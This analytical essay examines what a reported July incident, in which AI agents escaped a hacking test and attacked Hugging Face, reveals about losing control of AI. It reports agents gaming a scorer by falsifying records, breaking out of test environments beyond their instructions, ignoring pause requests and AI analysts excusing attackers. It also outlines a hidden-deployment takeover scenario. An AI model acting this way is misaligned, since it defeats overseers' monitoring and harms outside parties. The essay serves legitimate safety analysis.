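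Such a takeover would begin with a hidden deployment inside the AI company. The hidden copies would weaken the monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models as the company trained them. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its work to the same models, and governments and militaries might also come to depend on them.

Cotra expects fewer warnings because the July agents were hardly trying to hide from people. They falsified records to fool an automated scorer, and the investigators discovered this only on their second-to-last day. Agents that set out to deceive human investigators might leave much less evidence. Cotra also thinks that companies could make such problems less visible without fixing them.

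An internal failure could become self-sustaining without anyone noticing an escape, so the penalty on suspicion would stay at zero. The developer might not discover the failure, in which case it would have nothing to report. If it did, it would face a net penalty of 250 for reporting the failure against a gain of 100, and would keep quiet.

Some evidence suggests that investigators are already struggling to keep up. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how some of the AI agents that read the records for METR adopted the attackers' point of view. One AI analyst failed to identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as clearly malicious. Another suggested that the first had, if anything, been too harsh, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which meant the agents' own message board.

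The agents were less formidable than this makes them sound. OpenAI published messages in which one agent complained that others were blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause. But the agents rarely thought of asking a person to step in. According to Platformer, METR's search found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting humans to misbehaviour, and none in which it did.

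"More than half of the distance" is an impression, and nobody has a scale to check it against. Cotra's point about hiding is easier to defend because it assumes only that agents direct the same effort at a different audience.

### The case that the warnings worked

Scott Alexander was more hopeful in July. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he argues that most people don't accept that an obvious problem is coming until it arrives, but that they do pay attention then, which gives humanity "a few extra chances along the way". He doesn't expect this to work for a superintelligent AI, which would take care not to give any warning.

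After July, other developers disclosed failures, and OpenAI paused some of its training, which Alexander considered good evidence that the attack was not a publicity stunt. 80,000 Hours lists further responses. More than 100 companies signed a pledge in August to defend against AI-driven cyberattacks. Thirty House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, and Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

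Anthropic's chief executive had also changed his position before calling for a slowdown in September. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the previous few months had convinced him that investing in safety was not enough.

However, most of these responses were only statements. The August pledge contained no binding commitments. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's worries had not led Anthropic to delay its stock market listing. Amodei had compared outside monitoring by METR to banking supervision, and Karpf replies that bank regulators have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties.

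In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, welcomes Amodei's second essay, from November, as a step in the right direction. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland believes an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

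Earlier warnings had achieved much less. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that people ignored nearly all the would-be warning shots of the preceding nine months. Its first example is from November 2025, when Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude Code tool to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful operations. The hackers misused the tool deliberately, so the incident was a warning about what AI agents could do, not about misalignment.

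A closer comparison comes from inside OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a New York Times report that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the company added no new security measures, according to the employees.

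The Times saw the emails, though the employees spoke anonymously. The emails are the most direct public evidence of what OpenAI's managers were thinking before July, and they suggest haste rather than fear of what monitoring might reveal. They also show that OpenAI's response depended heavily on how far the failure had spread. OpenAI set aside a warning about unmonitored tests from two employees, then acted on the same problem at great expense once its agents had attacked another company. The optimists are right that an escaped failure changed what developers did, but their case is much weaker for internal failures, which leave the most time to act.

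### The case that the incidents say little about loss of control

Sceptics think the public has learned the wrong lesson. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices could have prevented the attack. In Khlaaf's view, talk of autonomous models suits OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its products look powerful. *Going rogue* quotes Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, who similarly blames the people who designed a test that rewarded only success and relaxed the normal security controls.

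The details give this view a good deal of support. The Institute for Security and Technology found the same three conditions in the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK incidents: some safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents could reach the internet. In each case the agents seemed to be trying to complete a task, or to look as if they had, and showed no sign of a broader goal.

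The test encouraged cheating. David Spies, whom Alexander quotes, points out that ExploitGym required agents to break into software through one particular flaw. Its designers knew there were other ways in, but instead of removing them, they had a language model judge afterwards whether an agent had used the intended flaw. An agent could therefore break in and still fail, which gave it a reason to find out what the judge would accept.

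In July, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research said he suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training. If so, the attack couldn't show that such training fails. He warned that people worried about misalignment would look foolish if they claimed too much and later evidence contradicted them.

Higgins (2026) fairly points out in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI's terms kept METR from examining whether the safeguards had been adequate. But Higgins also writes that the agents coordinated as instructed, which contradicts OpenAI's account.

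Better engineering probably would have prevented the attack, but the open route doesn't explain why the agents tried to get out. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's summary of OpenAI's July disclosure, earlier models had met the same obstacle in the test environment and given up. The newer models kept going. In another case, an OpenAI model spent about an hour looking for a way out of its test environment so that it could post results on a public website, although its instructions were to post them only on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

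A badly designed hacking test also can't explain the Medicare break-in, since that agent was only looking for health statistics. Shlegeris's caution applies less well to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose agents reproduced one of the exploits against Hugging Face.

The small amount of damage is weak evidence for either side. Alexander compares people who take comfort in it to a newly diagnosed cancer patient who relaxes because his first symptom is a mild cough. The comparison assumes that the danger will grow, which the sceptics dispute. But security experts who found the attack unremarkable weren't necessarily reassured. A panel at the cybersecurity training organisation SANS concluded that nothing in it was new and saw that as the warning, presumably because familiar methods had worked so well.

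### What each view predicts

Cotra's six-month forecast for a hidden deployment runs until about the end of February 2027. In a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) quotes Amodei's larger fear that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like July's could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. That would put the danger between March and September 2027. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed makes such short forecasts more plausible, though it covers only what models can do, not what they will try to do.

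The other two views don't come with dates, but they have consequences that people can check.

| View | What should happen next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The July attack may be the last clear warning | Agents become able to hide copies of themselves, and serious failures leave fewer visible signs | Agents that researchers instruct to hide copies of themselves keep failing, or monitors keep catching them |
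| Warnings work | Developers disclose internal failures sooner, and stay cautious after public attention fades | The next serious failure again becomes public only after it has harmed an outsider |
| The incidents were mainly bad engineering | Break-outs become rare once labs isolate and monitor their tests, even with more capable models | More capable models keep breaking out of tests that are well isolated and monitored |

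A year with no visible incidents would not settle the disagreement. Sceptics would expect such a year because the labs have repaired their test environments, and optimists would expect it because the labs have become more careful. Cotra could point out that a successful hidden deployment would also show no signs from outside. It is easier to settle the disagreement by testing more capable models in isolated, monitored environments, with investigators who are free to publish what the models try to do.
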